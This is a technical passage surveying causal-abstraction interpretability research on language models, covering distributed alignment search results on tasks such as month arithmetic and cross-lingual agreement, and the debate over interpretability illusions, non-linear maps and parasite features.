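DAS did best overall, though not in every case, and autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. No method did well on the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues were not surprised that DAS led, because only DAS uses the causal model to construct its directions, while the masks use it to choose among existing ones. They take the gap between DAS and the mask on neurons as evidence that directions not aligned with individual neurons are generally better units of analysis. Some of that gap may instead arise because DAS can fit many more parameters.

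A later competition used the same benchmark. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that one team raised the average score for a city's country from 58 to 70 percent by adding non-linear functions to DAS. They warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

### Months, weekdays and base-10 addition

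*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" by adding ordinary numbers, although its vectors for the months form a circle and it could instead move six steps around that. The paper's causal model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, takes the remainder after dividing by 12, and turns the resulting 2 into February. The divisor is 7 for weekdays and 24 for hours.

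The researchers ran DAS separately for each task at the last token of the prompt, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. They trained on 3,584 pairs and tested on another 512, with subspaces of at most 16 dimensions. They got the best results before and after the MLP in layer 18. An MLP is the part of a layer that expands a token's vector, applies a non-linear function and projects it back down.

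| Task | Starting item, before the MLP (%) | Amount added, before the MLP (%) | Answer, after the MLP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

After the MLP, IIA for the starting month drops by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs. But these scores alone don't show whether the model uses addition or the circle, because both algorithms take a month and an amount and produce another month.

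The researchers also swapped the answer subspace between tasks. When they copied it from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across all months prompts, over 60 percent of such swaps gave either the expected sum or that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. The researchers can only guess at why the extra 100 appeared. Prompts with sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, although both sums correspond to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve. In the other direction, copying from "6+8=" into a months prompt made the model output February. Swaps in this direction worked at least 40 percent of the time in all three tasks.

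Two further results are consistent with this account. Using probes, the researchers found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum appears. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the MLP in layer 18, whose activations rise and fall with the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent, whereas setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero lowered it only to 86 percent.

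The evidence is weaker for weekdays. Swaps from weekdays into addition gave sums that were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5, and the researchers adjusted their predictions to match. In another experiment, counting Saturday as 0 worked best. They have no good explanation for this numbering. They also studied only one model and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

### Grammar across fifteen languages

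*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS to test whether models handle the same grammatical feature in the same way across languages. It covers fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

For agreement between subject and verb, the causal model amounts to one variable with two values, singular and plural. "The man near the cabinet" calls for "is", and "The men near the cabinet" calls for "are". The other two constructions were the gender of a pronoun ("Mary lied because she") and questions with a missing object ("I know what she saw", as opposed to "I know that she saw the"). DAS learned a single direction a, of length 1, and the swap changed the base only along that direction:

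h_new = h(b) + (a · h(s) − a · h(b)) a

The researchers measured success by odds, which compare how much the probability of the source's word rises with how much the probability of the base's word falls. Unlike IIA, this measure can improve even if the base's word remains more likely. They learned each direction in one language and tested it, unchanged, on 100 new sentence pairs in another.

If a direction represents grammatical number, it should not affect unrelated words or constructions. One control kept the sentences but replaced "is" and "are" with irrelevant words such as "dog" and "run", and another applied the direction to a different construction. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in either control. It also mostly persisted when the researchers used new grammatical words, so the direction did not depend only on the training words. They could not run this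 test for pronoun gender.

Transfer was stronger between languages with more similar syntax, for all three constructions and at every sentence position tested. Language family alone did not explain the pattern. The amount of training text in a language had no consistent effect in the one model whose data is public, but that analysis covered only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

Finding a direction that controls grammatical number does not reveal the whole mechanism. Arabic, for example, has a dual form for two things as well as a singular and a plural. Boguraev and colleagues note that the dual might disrupt transfer from English, but that DAS could not identify it as part of the mechanism.

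### Inputs on which a causal model holds

An average IIA of 0.8 could mean that swaps fail at random, or that the causal model is right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Bucketing the Good Apples* by extending the 2021 search for consistent subsets. They call two inputs interchange-consistent if, for every variable, swaps in both directions give the output the causal model predicts. They then look for large groups in which at least 98 percent of pairs are consistent, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

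The first example is a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between items in the input. At one location, a variable for the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs at that location split into two groups, depending on whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so a location that holds only C can be mistaken for one that holds the answer.

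Such a location has an IIA of 0.81 if each comparison is true half the time. Swapping C has a different effect from swapping the answer only when C is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "A and B", which happens in 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/16 of pairs.

In the second example, Gemma-2-2B reads ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about one of them. The causal model has a variable for that statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of input pairs were consistent, but the causal model worked well for the first three statements and the last one. A classifier using Gemma's internal features picked out a set of new inputs on which IIA was 98 percent.

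The third example shows that a high score within a group can also mean little. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to look for a subspace that represents a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, and IIA on new inputs was only 14.3 percent. IIA was around 98 percent among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but in those cases the causal model predicts that the swap will change nothing. The subspace failed when the languages differed, and the researchers conclude that it separates a few major languages without representing language in general.

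## Counterexamples and theorems against the method, and the replies

A successful swap shows that changing a subspace changes the output in the predicted way. Since 2023, critics have argued that a swap can succeed even when the network doesn't use that subspace in its ordinary runs. Learned alignments are especially open to this objection because distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for alignments that make the swaps succeed.

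### A swap that opens an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a small network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2·h2 + h3

In ordinary runs, only the third neuron carries the input x to the output. The first neuron also holds x but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but is always zero.

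With base 1 and source 5, swapping h3 gives an output of 5, as it should if h3 holds x. Swapping h1 or h2 alone leaves the output at 1. But a swap along the diagonal between h1 and h2, the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, also succeeds:

1. The source activations (5, 0, 5) extend 5/√2 along v, and the base activations (1, 0, 1) extend 1/√2. The difference is 4/√2.
2. Moving the base by that difference along v adds (2, 2, 0).
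3. The hidden activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

The output changes to 5 although h3 keeps its base value of 1. The first neuron supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the second turns it into a change in the output. No ordinary input activates this path. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because a researcher who looked only at outputs would conclude that the network uses v to carry x.

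They expected to find the same thing in the MLP layers of transformers. An MLP's last weight matrix maps a long vector to a shorter one, so it must map many directions to zero. Changes along these directions, which form its null space, have no effect on their own. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so the null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. DAS can pick a direction in the null space that distinguishes the inputs and combine it with a normally inactive direction that affects the output.

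### Name position in GPT-2 Small

A typical test prompt was "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this position to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

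Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a single direction for name position in that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped activations along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John". They measured how far the swap reduced the logit difference, where the logit difference is the logarithm of the odds the model gives "Mary" over "John". A fall of more than 100 percent means the preference reverses on average. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

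| Swapped part | Fall in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

If the MLP carried the name's position, swapping the whole MLP should have moved the answer toward "John". Instead, it moved the answer slightly further toward "Mary". Removing the null-space part of the MLP direction also eliminated most of the direction's effect. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

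The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test. Every direction in the stream affects at least one later part of the model, so the researchers removed the component that does not affect the three main name-picking heads. They regard the residual-stream direction as a success for DAS.

In a second experiment, they found MLP directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that changed its answers about facts, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again vanished without the null-space part. They suggest that this explains why editing the MLP weights in a layer can alter a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store it, because the edit activates a similar unused path.

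### The reply, and a check of the test

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common in MLPs but reject the word "illusion". They argue that nothing requires the directions in which activations vary across inputs to avoid the null space of the next weight matrix, so overlap with it is normal and doesn't make a direction illusory.

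They also point out that the toy network can be described in more than one way, much as x − x + x copies x by two routes. Makelov and colleagues concede that their labels for the three neurons are artificial, because a rotation of the hidden layer gives v the role of h3, but respond that in a real transformer such a re-description would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream.

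Wu and colleagues then apply the critics' test to h3, the direction that both sides accept. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the null space is everything at right angles to that vector. Removing the null-space part of (0, 0, 1) leaves the row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, a swap along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 seems to fail.

That result depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. The swap formula uses the vector twice, once to measure the difference and once to apply it, so a short vector shrinks the change to a fifth. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the subspace that the row-space part spans, which calls for a vector of length 1. Calculating both versions from the two papers' definitions gives these outputs:

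| Original direction | Row-space part at its short length | Row-space part at length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h3 (accepted) | 1.8 | 5 |
| v (the supposed illusion) | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make h3 fail by even more, but in this network rescaling removes the failure. This correction doesn't help the critics' case, because v passes too. Only one direction, (0, 2, 1), affects the output here, so removing the null-space part of either h3 or v leaves the same direction. The toy case therefore can't show whether the test separates good alignments from bad ones. In GPT-2 Small, where hundreds of directions affect the MLP's output, the test did give different results for different directions.

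The reply's objections to the experiments are stronger. Wu and colleagues treat flipping 4 percent of answers as a failure to find any alignment, and contrast it with the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of around 85 percent in their Alpaca study. They add that the logit measure can show a large effect when the probabilities barely change. For example, if the probability of the preferred name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 percent.

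In that example, the model was almost undecided. On average, though, GPT-2 Small favored the right name by odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7 percent fall in the logit difference would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. The MLP direction therefore has a real effect, but it is usually too small to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size would together change it.

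The fact experiment has a more basic flaw because the researchers trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A causal model that returns the source's answer would therefore pass. This objection doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and templates.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got an IIA of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. Both sides therefore agree on where the information is. Geiger became a co-author of the illusion paper's 2024 conference version. The dispute did not settle whether a misleading direction could also reach a high IIA on new inputs.

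### Matching any network to any algorithm

With more flexible alignment maps than rotations, high scores are much easier to get. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* contains a proof that, if the map can be any invertible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
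- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Each input produces a unique pattern of activations, so the map can identify which base and source went into a swap. It can then send the mixture to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

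The researchers tested how far this happens in practice by replacing the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the hierarchical equality task, the non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers, which removed the earlier evidence about where the network combines the two relations. The maps also reached an IIA above 80 percent on small networks with random weights.

The researchers then used the name task with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The causal model's only variable represented which of the two names is repeated. IIA reached 100 percent on randomly initialized models of every size, although none of these models can do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

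The most flexible map scored nearly 100 percent throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, even long before the model learned the task at around step 3,000. The score for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. That makes rotations look more trustworthy, but the researchers say they can't justify this intuition formally, and rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy. The dilemma in the paper's title is that rotations can miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, while unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use.

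### The case for restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of computation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard are willing to keep the unrestricted definition as a minimal account of implementing an algorithm, because a researcher can learn even from a contrived map which changes to the network would produce which outputs.

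They argue that explanation requires more. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can judge whether both pairs are the same or both are different. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, whereas a lookup table fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. For an algorithm to predict what a network does with new inputs, the map must pick out variables in a form that the network can use. Linear maps are a plausible restriction because later layers can easily read information stored that way, though Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

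The name experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* supports Geiger and colleagues' emphasis on new inputs. When the test sentences used names that were absent from training, the non-linear map's IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues also stress that the contrived maps were hard to learn. This is true for the equality model that keeps the first object's identity, where even the non-linear map stayed near 50 percent, but not for the random language models, where the scores were perfect.

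### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions does not solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model's computation. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output. Swapping values along the combined direction makes the first direction appear to control the second.

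Their main example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the subject's gender determines the number of the verb: "The man next to the counter is" but "The woman next to the counter are". A language model has directions that distinguish men from women and others that shift the verb toward the plural, which could be combined to create a false link between gender and verb number.

Linear maps can connect them more easily than rotations, as a small example shows. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let the model choose "are" when a second coordinate, n, is above zero. Both sentences start at n = −1.5 and differ by 2 in g. A rotation has to measure this difference and apply the change along the same direction. The most it can raise n is 1, along a diagonal, which leaves n at −0.5 and the answer at "is". A general linear map can measure along g and apply the change along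 (1, 2). This adds 4 to n, raising it to 2.5 and changing the answer to "are".

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Their experiments use a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole vector, applies a linear map to two of the resulting coordinates, and swaps one of them.

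In Pythia-1b, this map made the subject's gender control the verb's number on held-out sentences. Plain rotations had some effect but did much worse. The false rule is harmless in itself, because no researcher would propose it. The second case is more worrying because it concerns the carried 1 in two-digit addition, a variable that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark treats as plausible.

Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers that 27 + 64 is 91. If the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, successfully swapping the carry variable should change the answer to 81. Rotations had failed to align this variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded in many layers. A researcher could easily have concluded that they had found the carry.

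Sutter and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that. They moved activations to different points in the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. The original prompts separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. Sutter and colleagues could also use the same carry information to change sums by amounts other than 10, which a real carry cannot do.

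Finally, Sutter and colleagues removed the two-dimensional subspace. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so the model hardly depends on it. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12 percent on average. They caution that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, and that Llama may still represent the carry non-linearly.

These results address a question the illusion dispute left open, because the swaps worked on held-out inputs. The null-space objection also does not apply to them, because the separating direction may encode something the model uses elsewhere, so a test that only removes null-space parts could miss the problem. The evidence against plain rotations is weaker, since rotations mostly failed to produce the false links.

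### Several perfect answers and unnatural activations

Even without a learned map, more than one algorithm can get a perfect score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports a search through networks small enough to check every group of neurons. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tested two algorithms that build this function from simpler logical steps. Both reached an IIA of 100 percent, each at several locations.

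The researchers leave open whether this is a defect. Any explanation that works may be enough for predicting or controlling a network, but someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs further criteria to choose between explanations.

Swaps can also produce activations that never occur in ordinary runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that several common methods produce such activations, including Boundless DAS on the Alpaca task.

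The departures are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they can also activate paths that are normally inactive, as in the three-neuron example. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. On the Alpaca task, this reduced the departures without lowering accuracy. The penalty may still miss some parasite features because, as Sutter and colleagues note, swapping these features can produce activations that occur naturally for other inputs.
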